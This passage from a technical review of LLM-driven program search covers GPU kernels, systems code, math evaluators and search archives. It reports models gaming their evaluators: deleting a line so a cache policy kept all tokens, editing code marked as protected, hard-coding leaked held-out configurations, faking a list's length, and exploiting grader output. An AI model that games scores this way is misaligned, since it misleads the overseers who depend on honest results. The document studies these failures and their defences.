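The same remedy would suit GPT-5.5's kernel for the three-dimensional Fourier transform. It has separate fast routines for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128 points, the three sizes in the search, and achieved a 2.95-fold speedup on them. For any other size, it uses the textbook formula, which takes 256 multiplications per output at a side of 256. The starting kernel uses a fast algorithm with eight stages at that size, so Gallego estimates that the arithmetic increases about 32-fold. GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 0.23 times the starting kernel's speed. This slowdown is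 smaller than the increase in arithmetic, probably because moving data already took up much of the starting kernel's time.

Telling a model the input sizes may not be enough to make it tailor a kernel to them. In an experiment in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models wrote kernels for ten stated input sizes, with no selection afterwards. They reused the same few settings for dividing up the work regardless of size, and in matrix multiplication three values covered up to 78% of the kernels. This supports Gallego's view that selection and feedback produce the tuning, but only indirectly, because the tasks differed and these settings are just one way to specialise a kernel.

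### Carry-less multiplication without a branch

Carry-less multiplication is long multiplication in binary without carrying, so 1 + 1 gives 0. For example, multiplying 11 by 11 gives 101, whereas ordinary binary multiplication gives 1001. Apple's GPUs have no instruction for carry-less multiplication, so the kernel has to compute it using simpler operations.

Opus rewrote a subroutine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. The new version makes a table of the first number's products with each of the 16 possible four-bit values. It then works through the second number four bits at a time and looks up each product. This is fast as long as the table stays in registers.

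During the search, the kernel multiplied 128-bit values, and the compiler inlined three copies of the subroutine in each thread's code. The kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting version. The held-out configuration used 256-bit values. Each multiplication then took five 128-bit products, so the compiler inlined 15 copies. The registers could no longer hold all the data, so the tables spilled into slower memory and the speed fell to 0.34 times that of the starting kernel.

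The new code contains no test of the configuration, and the 256-bit case does not appear in Opus's explanations over ten rounds. Gallego still classes the result as fingerprinting, arguing that the configuration affects the kernel through the compiler. Instance overfitting is a better description, because nothing in the kernel checks for a configuration. Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrote more general subroutines for the same task, and their gains were slightly larger on the held-out configuration than in the search.

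### Errors in code that the search never ran

A correctness check tests only the code that runs during it. In one cryptographic task, kernels had to compute remainders after division by a prime, which they could do quickly by multiplying by a precomputed constant. Gemini wrote separate code for two primes, but every search configuration used the first, so the search could not detect errors in the code for the second. Gemini's constant for the second prime was wrong by 5 in about 9 billion. The kernel achieved a 36.5-fold gain in the search but failed the held-out check. GPT-5.5 also wrote separate code for the second prime, with the correct constant, and its gain fell from 46.0-fold in the search to 27.2-fold on the held-out configuration.

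The second such failure was in a kernel that draws random samples from a distribution in d dimensions. Opus wrote fast versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the sizes used in the search, and used the 32-dimensional version for all other sizes. The kernel achieved a 10.6-fold speedup in the search, but with 24 dimensions it processed 32 entries when only 24 existed, and the samples' covariance missed its target by about ten standard deviations. Gemini kept code that handles any number of dimensions, and its kernel ran 17.6 times as fast as the starting one in the held-out test.

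Benchmarks that check only one shape are more likely to miss such errors. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), the widely used KernelBench draws five random inputs, all of the same shape. A kernel that mishandles the leftover elements when the data don't divide evenly into blocks can pass every time. The paper's own test, which varies the shapes, caught all nine faulty kernels in a collection of 24 and passed the 15 correct ones. The researchers assembled the collection to test their method, so it doesn't show how often models write such faults.

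A kernel can also be correct on all data but fast only on data like those used in the search. One task sorts points on an elliptic curve into buckets and adds up each bucket. The points were spread evenly during the search, but about 38% of them went to a single bucket in the held-out data. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to one thread, so the other threads had to wait for the one with the fullest bucket, and the kernel's speedup fell from 6.87 times to 1.02. Opus's kernel reserved space for the number of points expected from an even spread and used a slow fallback for any overflow, and its speedup fell from 8.36 times to 1.18. Gallego counts the first kernel as a failure and the second as a transfer, although both lost nearly all of their speedup.

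### Held-out configurations named in the task description

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake. The description for Kyber, an encryption standard, gave the modulus as 3329 or 8380417, but the search used only 3329. GPT-5.5's winner had separate code for each modulus. In all, four winners on these three tasks had special code for the held-out configuration, and all four passed the test.

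Gallego then reran the three tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out configuration removed from everything the model saw. The evaluator stayed the same. The table compares these runs with the first ones. Each figure is the held-out speedup, and an asterisk marks a winning program with special code for the held-out configuration.

| Task | Model | First run, named | Repeat, named | Repeat, removed |
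|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hash | Opus 4.7 | 9.85 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Keccak hash | Gemini 3.1 | 15.7* | 14.30* | 11.01 |
| Keccak hash | GPT-5.5 | 11.0 | 10.49* | 10.53 |
| Kyber transform | Opus 4.7 | 2.21 | wrong output | 2.29 |
| Kyber transform | Gemini 3.1 | 3.96 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Kyber transform | GPT-5.5 | 4.08* | 2.31* | 0.68 |
| WOTS hash chain | Opus 4.7 | 17.5 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
| WOTS hash chain | Gemini 3.1 | 16.3* | 16.33* | 20.32 |
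| WOTS hash chain | GPT-5.5 | 15.4* | 20.90 | 20.79* |

All four special cases in the middle column disappeared when the description no longer named the configuration. A new one appeared in GPT-5.5's hash chain, but that kernel has tuned code for a range of common widths, and the held-out width is a public standard. The experiment is good evidence that the models had copied the configurations from the descriptions.

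Removing the names barely changed the overall pass rate, which was seven out of nine with them and eight out of nine without. Both Keccak configurations use the same underlying operation, so a kernel without special code transferred just as well. The two Kyber moduli need different arithmetic, and GPT-5.5's result on Kyber fell from 2.31 to 0.68. Gallego takes this as proof that the special code had hidden a failure to generalise.

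That is plausible, but a single pair of runs can't establish it. Opus and Gemini moved in the opposite direction on the same task, from failing to passing. Gemini's held-out result had also differed between two runs with the same description, at 3.96 times in one and 0.54 times in the other, a gap at least as large as GPT-5.5's fall.

The 30% figure understates how often kernels recognised a configuration, because the four disclosed cases count as transfers. Counting them as failures would raise it to 20 of 53, or 38%. The 30% figure also overstates the problem, because two of the 16 failures had no room to improve and three involved no recognition. The first two rows of the earlier table account for 11 wins (21%), or 15 (28%) with the four disclosed cases. But many of those four would probably have transferred without the special code, as the Keccak and hash-chain results suggest.

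### How much the counts could change

The causes in the table also depend partly on judgement. A language model graded each case from the complete record of the run, citing specific code or measurements as required, and Gallego reviewed the grades. A second model then graded 21 cases (the 16 failures and five kernels with code for a named configuration) without seeing the first grades, and agreed with them on 15. It judged that two of the nine kernels in the first row, including the carry-less multiplication kernel, had instead overfitted to the statistics of the search configurations. It also attributed both of the small losses in the third row to noise. With its grades, the counts in the table's four rows would be seven, two, three and four.

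The heat-flow task in the scientific suite provided an accidental check that supports the doubts about the small losses. Neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 beat the starting kernel, so the final test compared that kernel with itself. Gallego measured speedups of 0.86 and 0.82, where the true value was 1. Five of the suite's seven failures had held-out results between 0.88 and 1.01, so errors of that size could have made some real gains look like failures. Even if all five programs had actually transferred, the overall failure rate would still be 21%. The cryptographic results are probably more reliable, since repeated measurements of the search score varied by less than 1% on three of those tasks, though by about 10% on the number-theoretic transform.

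The study used one chip and ran each task once per model, except that Gallego repeated three of Opus's cryptographic runs. The hash-chain kernel transferred again, with almost the same speedup. The sumcheck kernel failed again, but for a different reason. In the carry-less multiplication task, all ten new kernels were correct but slower than the starting one, so there was no improvement whose transfer could be tested. Gallego concludes that the gap comes from the task and the selection pressure rather than from a lucky run. The repeats are not enough to support that conclusion, because only one of the two failures recurred.

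The counts are also too small to rank the models. All six of Gemini's wins in the scientific suite transferred, and Gallego described it as the most robust of the three models. But Gemini also produced four of the nine failures in the cryptographic suite, more than either of the others.

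## Systems code that breaks unchecked rules or fails on new workloads

A GPU kernel computes a fixed function, so its evaluator can compare each output with a known answer. Schedulers, caches and load balancers usually have many valid outputs, some better than others. Their evaluators must score each output's quality and check that it follows the task's rules, which leaves more room for exploits.

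### A cache policy that kept every token

A language model stores numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt, and it reads this KV cache whenever it writes a new token. The cache for a long prompt can take up more memory than the model. An eviction policy saves memory by scoring the tokens after the model has read the prompt and discarding the keys and values of those with the lowest scores.

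*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better eviction policies. The evaluator limited how many tokens each policy could keep, then scored the model on RULER, a set of long-prompt tasks such as finding a stated fact. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.7 with its full cache. When policies had to discard 88% of the cache, the model scored 70.6 with the best of five hand-written policies.

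Two evolved policies scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the uncompressed score, so the researchers inspected the tokens that the policies kept and found that neither had discarded any. Both policies used a standard function that moves the k highest-scoring tokens to the end of the list. The language model had deleted the next instruction, which cuts the list down to those k tokens. For example, if the budget is two tokens out of five and tokens 2 and 3 score highest, the function might return the order 4, 1, 5, 2, 3. The original code then keeps only tokens 2 and 3, while the edited code keeps all five.

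The evaluator accepted any list without comparing its length with the budget. The search had used only a fraction of RULER, but the full set also gave 95.6, so the additional questions didn't reveal the problem.

Poudel and colleagues added a check that each policy returns exactly the permitted number of distinct tokens. A policy that fails is now invalid and can't become a parent, however high it scores. They also restored the missing instruction in both policies and scored them again. The two had received the same score with the exploit, but now one got 68.2, in the same range as the five hand-written policies, and the other got 27.0, worse than all of them.

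The same exploit appeared in a longer run of 1,500 rounds. This time the researchers had marked the token-selection code as off limits, so the model would change only the scoring formula. By round 1,073, the search had found a formula that scored 90.7 with 83% of the cache discarded, close to the 91.2 of the team's best policy. By round 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 had replaced it. In that program, the model had edited the protected code and removed the same instruction. The markings were only comments in the file. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention them, and the software that applied the model's edits did not enforce them.

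The length check would have rejected this winner, so it was evidently not applied during the run. The new check is looser for policies that keep tokens in blocks, because the total then depends on the code that selects the blocks. Judging by the paper's description, a policy that rewrote this code to keep every block could still pass.

### Missing experts and missing data

Some language models divide a layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Operators spread the experts over several GPUs, and a popular expert can overload the GPU that holds it. A load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. Its balance score is the average load per GPU divided by the highest load on any GPU, so a perfect balance scores 1.

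Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran three open-source search systems on this and nine other systems tasks. One evolved load balancer achieved high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. In a model with 256 experts, that would leave only about eight, which are easy to balance, but no expert would be available to process tokens meant for the other 248. The researchers corrected the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

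Two more exploits arose when the model could rewrite the whole program. In Cloudcast, the program plans how to copy a dataset from one cloud region to several others. One candidate cut the cost 90% by not sending some of the data. In Prism, the program assigns language models to GPUs with limited memory. One candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Code that relied on the limit then raised an error, which the candidate caught and ignored.

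Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and subtler with full rewrites, and they recommend starting with small edits inside a marked region. The cache example shows that marking a region protects the rest of the code only if the software rejects edits outside it.

They also argue that systems problems suit program search because correctness is usually easy to verify. Their examples partly support this. It is simple to check that every expert has a copy or that all the data arrives. But somebody has to realise that the check is needed, and for the load balancer nobody did until a program had broken the rule.

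Other gains in the study appear genuine. The best load balancer took 1.51 milliseconds to rearrange the experts, compared with 19.5 milliseconds for an unpublished version from an AI company, and balanced the load equally well. It uses operations on whole arrays instead of a loop and assigns experts to GPUs in zigzag order, so a GPU that gets a heavier expert in one round gets a lighter one in the next.

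### A list with a false length

A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues described an AlphaEvolve program that misled the evaluator. The program had invented a new type of list and, in the mathematician's words, "updated the meaning of length." A Python program can define its own list type and choose what the standard length function returns for it. If a search rewards the longest list of points that satisfies some condition, the function could return a thousand for a list of ten points. An evaluator can prevent this by copying the items into an ordinary list before counting them.

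The system's interface included a second language model that looked for known loopholes before a search began. It caught common loopholes, but others appeared during the searches. The study covered 11 mathematicians and more than 2,300 experiments. Bäuerle and colleagues describe exploits as frequent but give no count.

### Imprecise checks in mathematics

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, some exploits come from approximation rather than a missing rule. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all of those points, so it passes, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them.

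Numerical integration has a similar weakness. In one problem, the aim was to find a function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

[smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t between 0 and 1] / [∫ |f(x)| dx]².

Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one. The evaluator's numerical integration was wrong for these functions, so their scores were impossibly high. A proven limit makes such an exploit easy to recognise, but systems code rarely has one. For the cache policies, the uncompressed score served much the same purpose.

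The researchers say they would now restrict the search to bounded step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The integrals then become finite sums, with no gaps between sample points to exploit. They did not return to this problem, but the same restriction worked on related ones, where AlphaEvolve improved several known bounds. An irregular answer can still be valid. The best function for one of those related problems has 50,000 steps and is also highly irregular.

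An evaluator can safely tolerate small errors if a proof shows that they don't affect the result. The kissing problem is to find how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The evaluator adds up the overlaps, but the total often can't reach exactly zero because of rounding errors. The researchers accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰, which are small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists. With this tolerance, AlphaEvolve raised the largest known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

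In another problem, the researchers used a geometry library to measure the total area covered by overlapping triangles and checked the result by sampling points. A program is unlikely to exploit both methods in the same way, and systems code can be cross-checked in a similar way.

### Comparing an evolved program with the original

A program can follow every rule and still fail on workloads that the search did not include. Cheng and colleagues evolved schedulers for cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. Schedulers evolved on a single availability pattern did worse on unseen patterns, and more varied examples reduced the problem.

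*AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for such failures. It runs the original and evolved programs on the same workload and looks for cases where the evolved one is worse. The comparison doesn't require a known best answer, and a workload that is equally hard for both programs doesn't count against the evolved one.

The tool works in five steps:

1. It reads the evaluator's code to list the parameters of a workload, such as the number of GPUs. A language model infers the valid range of each parameter and any constraints between them. In Prism, for example, each model must fit on a single GPU.
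2. It generates trial workloads and runs the original program on them. If the original fails, the language model corrects the ranges.
3. Four agents, one for each type of weakness, modify the workloads to widen the gap between the two programs.
4. The tool counts how often each line of the evolved program runs and favours workloads that produce a new pattern, so that the agents don't keep finding the same fault.
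5. It groups the bad workloads by the function that dominates the evolved program's run, and counts each group as one weakness.

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 evolved programs, the highest-scoring one from each combination of five applications, three search systems (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) and two models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6). The applications were Prism, Cloudcast, the expert load balancer, a scheduler for database transactions, and a program that reorders tables to make language-model queries cheaper. The tool found 49 weaknesses.

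| Weakness | What happens on at least one valid workload | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | The evolved program exceeds a set multiple of the original's time | 25 |
| Memory | It exceeds a set multiple of the original's peak memory | 11 |
| Correctness | It fails where the original succeeds | 7 |
| Solution quality | It gets a lower score than the original | 6 |

The first two counts depend on the multiples the user chooses. The weaknesses were unevenly spread. The transaction scheduler from AdaEvolve and GPT-5 had nine, while the load balancer from the same pair had none. All six Prism programs had at least one, even though Cheng and colleagues had reported one of their clearer gains, about 21%, on Prism.

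The transaction scheduler with nine weaknesses uses extra time and memory because it searches more than the original program does. The original builds one schedule, sampling a few of the remaining transactions at each position and adding the one with the best score. The evolved program explores many partial schedules and stores the score of each one it has tried. It stops only after a set number of consecutive failed attempts at improvement, so each success restarts the count and the search can continue for a long time.

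The quality comparison uses the evaluator's own score, so it can't detect a program that exploits that score. For example, a cache policy that kept every token would beat the original on nearly every workload. The memory comparison could expose this policy, but only if the measurement included the cache.

### Model placement on a larger cluster

Prism has to place M language models on G GPUs. Each GPU's pressure is the demand from its models divided by the memory left for their caches, and a good placement keeps the highest pressure low. The original 45-line program sorts the models by demand and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest current pressure. Checking every GPU for each model takes O(MG) steps.

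The version from OpenEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6 has 66 lines. For every GPU that could take a model, it calculates the resulting pressure and then scans all the other GPUs to compute a penalty. The scan adds another factor of G, so the running time becomes O(MG²).

| Cluster | Original, M × G | Evolved, M × G² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models, 10 GPUs | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
| 400 models, 200 GPUs | 80,000 steps | 16,000,000 steps |

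If each step took a microsecond, the evolved program would need 2 milliseconds on the small cluster and the original 0.2 milliseconds, a difference nobody would notice. On the large cluster, the evolved program would need 16 seconds and the original 0.08 seconds. A cluster may have to move its models whenever demand shifts, and it would keep running with the old placement during those 16 seconds.

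This slowdown would be easy to avoid. The penalty depends only on the highest pressure among the other GPUs, so the program could find the two highest pressures once per model and reuse them, which would bring the running time back to O(MG). Prism's score does not include running time, so this change would not have improved the program's score.

Engram's version, also written by Claude Opus 4.6, has 456 lines. It tries many orders and placement rules, then improves each result in up to 25 rounds of moving and swapping models between pairs of GPUs. The number of pairs grows from 45 with ten GPUs to 19,900 with 200.

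OpenEvolve's version can also produce worse placements than the original. It multiplies each model's demand by its size before sorting, so small models with heavy traffic may be placed late, when few good places remain. Based on manual inspection, Zhou and colleagues describe a loss of quality in Engram's version too. Their tool found no quality weakness in any Engram program, so it missed at least one if the inspection was right.

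### One shortcut, two weaknesses

The load balancer from AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6 has a shortcut that reduces quality on some workloads and causes a crash on others. The original program adds copies of experts one at a time and, after each copy, recalculates which expert has the highest load per copy. The evolved program gives each of the 20 most heavily loaded experts a copy before it recalculates.

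Suppose three experts have loads of 100, 30 and 20, and there is room for three more copies. The original gives all three to the first expert, whose load per copy falls to 50, then 33, then 25. The highest load per copy is then 30, on the second expert. A program that assigns all three copies in one batch gives one to each expert, so the highest load per copy is 50, on the first expert.

The program crashes when there are fewer experts than copies in a batch. With 8 experts and 288 copies, it tries to read 20 entries from a list that has only 8. The original doesn't crash because it needs only one expert at a time.

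### How common the bad workloads are

An adversarial search can show that bad workloads exist, but not that they are common. In bin packing, Sim and colleagues' adversarial search found instances favouring each of almost all the rules, including weak ones. AICHILLES also searches in only one direction, so it doesn't look for workloads on which the original program does unusually badly.

Some of the bad workloads may never occur in practice. For example, a system with 8 experts and 288 copies would average 36 copies of each expert, and probably no one would run such a system. AICHILLES treats the workload as valid because it satisfies the inferred constraints and the original program can handle it.

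Zhou and colleagues also tried random testing and three other methods for six hours each. None found a loss of quality, while AICHILLES found six. This shows that directed search helps, but it also suggests that workloads causing such losses are rare among randomly chosen ones. Real workloads are not random, so an operator might encounter these losses more or less often than random testing would.

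Other weaknesses are more predictable. An O(MG²) program will be slower than an O(MG) one on practically any large cluster, whatever the workload. The evolved load balancer also fell further behind the original as the number of experts and layers grew.

How much a weakness matters depends on how often it occurs as well as how severe it is. A program that gains 20% on most workloads and loses 50% on the rest still improves on average if the workloads where it loses make up less than about 29% of the total. That calculation is less useful for crashes, since a single crash can stop the whole service.

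### Adding the weakness search to the loop

Zhou and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. First, they warned the model about all four types in the prompt, but the resulting programs for all five applications still had at least one weakness each. Second, they ran AICHILLES for 100 iterations on every new candidate. If AICHILLES found a bad workload, they gave the candidate a penalty of −100 and showed the model that workload.

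The table gives each program's score on the original benchmark. Higher is better except for Cloudcast, where the score is a cost.

| Application | Original program | Evolved | Evolved with warnings | Evolved with AICHILLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Table reordering | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
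| Expert load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Cloudcast | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

AICHILLES found no weaknesses in the final programs, but much of the improvement had disappeared. On Prism, the gain fell from about 20% to nothing, and on transaction scheduling it fell from about 50% to 3.9%. The load balancer's score rose, but this may be variation between runs, especially since the score includes a measured running time. If the rise is real, it shows that a more robust program doesn't always score lower.

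AICHILLES both filtered candidates during the search and tested the winners, so the clean results are weaker evidence than a held-out test would provide. A longer search for weaknesses or a different tool might still find some, as the manual inspection of Engram's Prism program suggests.

The lost gains may still have been real, because the penalty applied to any weakness that AICHILLES found, however rarely it would matter. The first evolved Prism program produced better placements on the benchmark's workloads, and an operator with similar workloads might still get much of that benefit. The operator could run both programs, calculate the pressure of each placement before moving any models, and use the placement with the lower pressure. If the evolved program takes too long on a large cluster, the operator can stop it and use the original's placement.

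## How incumbents, archives and retention rules spread a false winner

A program with a false score does limited harm if it appears in the last round of a search, because the user can still go back to an earlier program. If it appears in the tenth round of a thousand, the search may build on it for the remaining 990. The damage depends on the retention rule and on whether the program won by luck or through a fault that its descendants can inherit.

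### An incumbent with a lucky score

Suppose a search keeps a single incumbent and scores each program once, with noise of 3 points. The incumbent's true quality is 50, but it happened to score 57, about the highest score expected among 50 equally good programs (the winner's curse). The search stores the 57 and never measures the program again.

The model then writes a child with a true quality of 53, which is a real improvement. To replace the incumbent, the child must score more than 57 on its only evaluation, 1.33 standard deviations above its true quality. The chance of that is about 9%, so the search would reject about 91% of such improvements.

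If the evaluator scores both programs afresh ten times and averages the results, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/10), or 1.34 points. The child's real lead of 3 points is 2.24 standard errors, so it wins about 99% of the time. A single fresh score for each program provides much of this benefit, since it gives the child a 76% chance of winning and requires only one extra evaluation per comparison.

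A child that beats 57 has usually also scored above its true quality. On average, a child of true quality 53 that replaces the incumbent has a stored score of 58.4. This raises the score to beat by more than 1 point, so the next improvement must also beat an inflated score. Even a child no better than the incumbent has a 1% chance of beating 57, so over 100 rounds there is a 63% chance that at least one such child replaces the incumbent and raises the score to beat without any real improvement.

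Every new program descends from the incumbent. The search discards the better child's code along with its score, so later prompts contain the incumbent's code instead. The model tends to keep whatever seems to have produced the incumbent's score.

Whether a child program inherits a false gain depends on why its parent won. If the parent was lucky, the child is scored with new noise and has no advantage. If the parent exploits the evaluator or relies on features of the scored instances, the child can copy the code responsible and get the same false gain. A lucky winner therefore mainly blocks better programs, while an exploit also spreads to later programs. Re-scoring on the same evaluator removes only the lucky winner, as the example of the cache policy that kept every token shows.

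### Lists, islands and grids

A search that keeps the ten best programs is less vulnerable to a single lucky score, because a new program only has to beat the tenth-best stored score. If that score is 54, the child of true quality 53 is kept 37% of the time, compared with 9% under a single incumbent.

Exploits can still take over the list. Suppose one of the ten programs uses an exploit to outscore every honest program, and all its children inherit the exploit. The search draws parents at random from the list. At first only one round in ten produces another program with the exploit, but each new one displaces an honest program and makes the next more likely. On average, programs with the exploit fill all ten places in about 28 rounds. They would fill the list sooner if the search favoured high-scoring parents.

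Islands slow the spread of a false winner by dividing the programs into separate populations. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a common version, in which the search periodically copies the top-scoring programs from one island to another. FunSearch instead periodically clears the weakest islands and restarts them with programs from the surviving ones, as *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) explains. Both methods keep a false winner out of most islands for a while, but then copy it to others because of its high score.

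Suppose one of ten islands contains an exploit. At each reset, the search empties the five lowest-scoring islands and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. The exploit's island always survives. On average, the exploit is on two islands after the first reset, four after the second and about seven after the third.

MAP-Elites, which AlphaEvolve combines with islands, stores programs in a grid. Each cell represents a type of behaviour, such as a way of walking, and holds the highest-scoring program of that type. A false winner can displace only the program in its own cell, so programs in other cells remain available as parents. This protection fails if the false winner or its descendants can reach many cells. For instance, if the grid sorts programs by length, an exploit that consists of deleting one instruction works in programs of every length and can take over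 many cells.

Measures of code may not separate programs well by behaviour. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language-model agent. It compared 137 evolved versions and found that most of the differences in text were rewordings rather than changes in structure. Among the 31 versions with scores, the difference in code between two harnesses barely correlated with the difference in their results (0.03). A grid based on such measures could look diverse while most of its cells held the same idea.

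### Archives of robot controllers under noise

The best measurements of noisy archives come from research on evolving robot controllers without language models. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) tested MAP-Elites and several alternatives on four simulated tasks, one with a robot arm and three with walking robots. Noise affected either the measurements or the robot's starting position, so the same controller could get a different score and land in a different archive cell each time it ran.

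They measured how far each archive misjudged its own contents. After a search, they ran every stored controller another 512 times, took the median result and used it to place the controller in a new grid. The *QD-score* adds up the quality of the controllers in all filled cells. The loss is the share of the stored QD-score that disappears in the corrected grid:

loss = (stored QD-score − corrected QD-score) / stored QD-score.

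MAP-Elites had the highest loss of the main methods on every task. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) call such archives "illusory" because many of the solutions in them are recorded with the wrong quality or behaviour.

Flageat and Cully also ran a version of MAP-Elites that filled its grid with new random controllers in every generation and never used stored ones as parents. Comparing it with ordinary MAP-Elites helps separate the effect of storing lucky winners from the effect of breeding them. The random version's records were more accurate on three of the four tasks. On Walker, a two-dimensional walking robot, its corrected QD-score was also higher, so breeding from the archive did worse there than generating controllers at random.

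Flageat and Cully's explanation is that ordinary MAP-Elites keeps testing slight variations of its stored controllers, so essentially the same controller has many chances to get a lucky score. Random search rarely tests nearly the same controller twice. The comparison is imperfect because random search also differs in how well it improves controllers. The random version did not keep more accurate records on the hardest task, Ant, which uses a three-dimensional robot.

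The grid is meant to preserve diversity, but it can also give an advantage to programs with the least reliable scores, because erratic controllers can spread across it. A steady gait lands in roughly the same cell each time, but an unreliable one may land in several, and it or its descendants can win a place wherever a run happens to go well. Flageat and Cully credit the observation that erratic controllers spread this way to earlier work by Engebraaten and colleagues.

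Flageat and Cully found that the obvious remedy, testing each newcomer several times before admitting it, worked surprisingly badly. It did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites with the smallest evaluation budget, and no better on two of the tasks. They suggest that early controllers are often unreliable but contain ideas that later ones need, so a strict entry test removes useful parents. Repeated testing may also have hurt by leaving fewer evaluations for new controllers. Every method had the same number of evaluations per generation, so a search with 1,024 evaluations and eight tests per controller can try only 128 new controllers each generation.

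Archive-sampling, a method that re-tests the archive, worked better. It runs every stored controller once more at the start of each generation and updates its average. If a controller's average falls, one of the few reserves kept in its cell can replace it. In the earlier example, the lucky incumbent's average would fall from 57 to about 53.5 after one re-test and to about 51 after six. The search can therefore admit an unproven program and remove it later if its first score was lucky.

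A variant also tests newcomers more often as evidence about the stored controllers accumulates. These two methods produced the best corrected archives on Ant. Deep-Grid, which repeats no tests, was the best method on the other three tasks. It keeps several controllers in each cell and lets a newcomer replace any of them, whatever their scores, so a lucky controller can't stay indefinitely.

When a language model writes the candidates, re-testing a stored program requires no new call to that model, so it adds little time if the evaluator takes a second and the model takes a minute. But re-testing an agent scaffold is expensive, because each evaluation makes many model calls. A search could save money by re-testing only the programs that are about to replace an incumbent, become parents or move to another island.

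Grillotti and colleagues propose repairing the archive after the search. Their method re-tests each controller, assigns it to the cell that matches its average behaviour, and adjusts it to perform more consistently. They report improvements of at least 50% in the quality and coverage of any given archive. A repair at that stage can't recover better programs that the search rejected, although it can look for replacements.

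### One bad program among 114 independent draws

Smith's study suggests that selection can produce a false winner without any archive. The task was to write a program that finds motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The search score came from 15 synthetic test cases, and the held-out score came from real DNA around the binding sites of 53 proteins. A held-out score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

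As a control for his iterative searches, Smith collected two pools of programs that the model, GLM-4.7, had written independently and without seeing any scores. He simulated choosing the program with the best search score from batches of different sizes. In one pool of 114 programs, larger batches led to worse held-out results because the program with the highest search score did badly on real DNA. The other pool contained no such program, and its held-out results improved with batch size before levelling off.

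This reproduces the failure in one of two pools, and it depends on a single program. A random batch of 15 from the pool of 114 would include that program 13% of the time, so most batches would not contain it if a selector drew each one independently. But a search that stored the program could use it as a parent in every later round.

Several iterative searches also ended with search scores near or above 1.0, while the best independent program scored 0.869. The next table compares some of these programs.

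| Program | Highest search score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Best independent program on held-out data | 0.802 | 0.876 |
| Best program from one CodeEvolve search | 0.836 | 0.882 |
| Late program from search G5 | 1.019 | 0.699 |
| Final programs from searches that reached the top of the scale | about 1.0 | 0.58 to 0.60, or no motifs found |

The first two rows look slightly better than they should because Smith selected them by their held-out scores. The decline within search G5 does not have this selection bias. While the search score kept rising, the held-out score went from 0.816 for an early program to 0.844 for a middle one and 0.699 for a late one. The search had replaced a program that worked on real DNA with one that did worse on it.

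G5's winner also spread outside its own search. A temporary leak let two supposedly independent runs read the study's leaderboard, and both submitted exact copies of the winning program. Smith detected the copies and deleted 36 runs from the affected period. If the copies had stayed in, they would have looked like independent evidence for the program.

High search scores did not always lead to such a collapse. The most successful search design gave the model only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline and its last attempt. Ten such searches reached an average search score of 0.891, compared with an expected 0.846 for the best of 15 independent programs. Their best held-out score was 0.874, almost the same as the best independent program's 0.876. Iteration raised the search score without a clear gain or obvious harm on real DNA.

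### Acceptance rules in Harmony Harness

Yu and colleagues describe a more extreme false score. Their harnesses had to repair gaps in real C and C++ code so that the program passed its tests and blocked a known attack. The starting harness did both on 46.7% of the 30 tasks used in the search. One evolved version scored 100%, but its code was not secure.

This version came from a search that accepted any child whose functional pass rate did not fall. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, because the harness could not edit the files that scored it. But this search also differed from their usual one in letting the model read the grader's raw error output. The acceptance rule did not test security, so it admitted children regardless of their effect on real security, but it can't explain a perfect security score on its own. Some of that score must have come from what the model wrote after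 seeing the output, or from the choice of the final winner.

They saw a milder version of the problem when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, another system that evolves coding agents. Some of the agents it retained treated every task as involving the kind of memory error common in the search tasks. One, for example, treated every fault as an out-of-bounds read in text-decoding code. Such agents were right often enough to be accepted. The system's security score rose 20 points on the search tasks but did not rise on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash.

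Harmony Harness itself keeps several incumbents, each for a different balance between functionality and security. For weights λ₁ and λ₂, it gives each harness a penalty:

penalty = max(λ₁ × functionality shortfall, λ₂ × security shortfall).

Each shortfall is the distance from the best value that any harness has scored so far. A child replaces an incumbent if the child's penalty is lower, but it can replace at most two neighbouring incumbents. This cap limits how far a false winner can spread at once, but the winner's children can still replace the other incumbents later.

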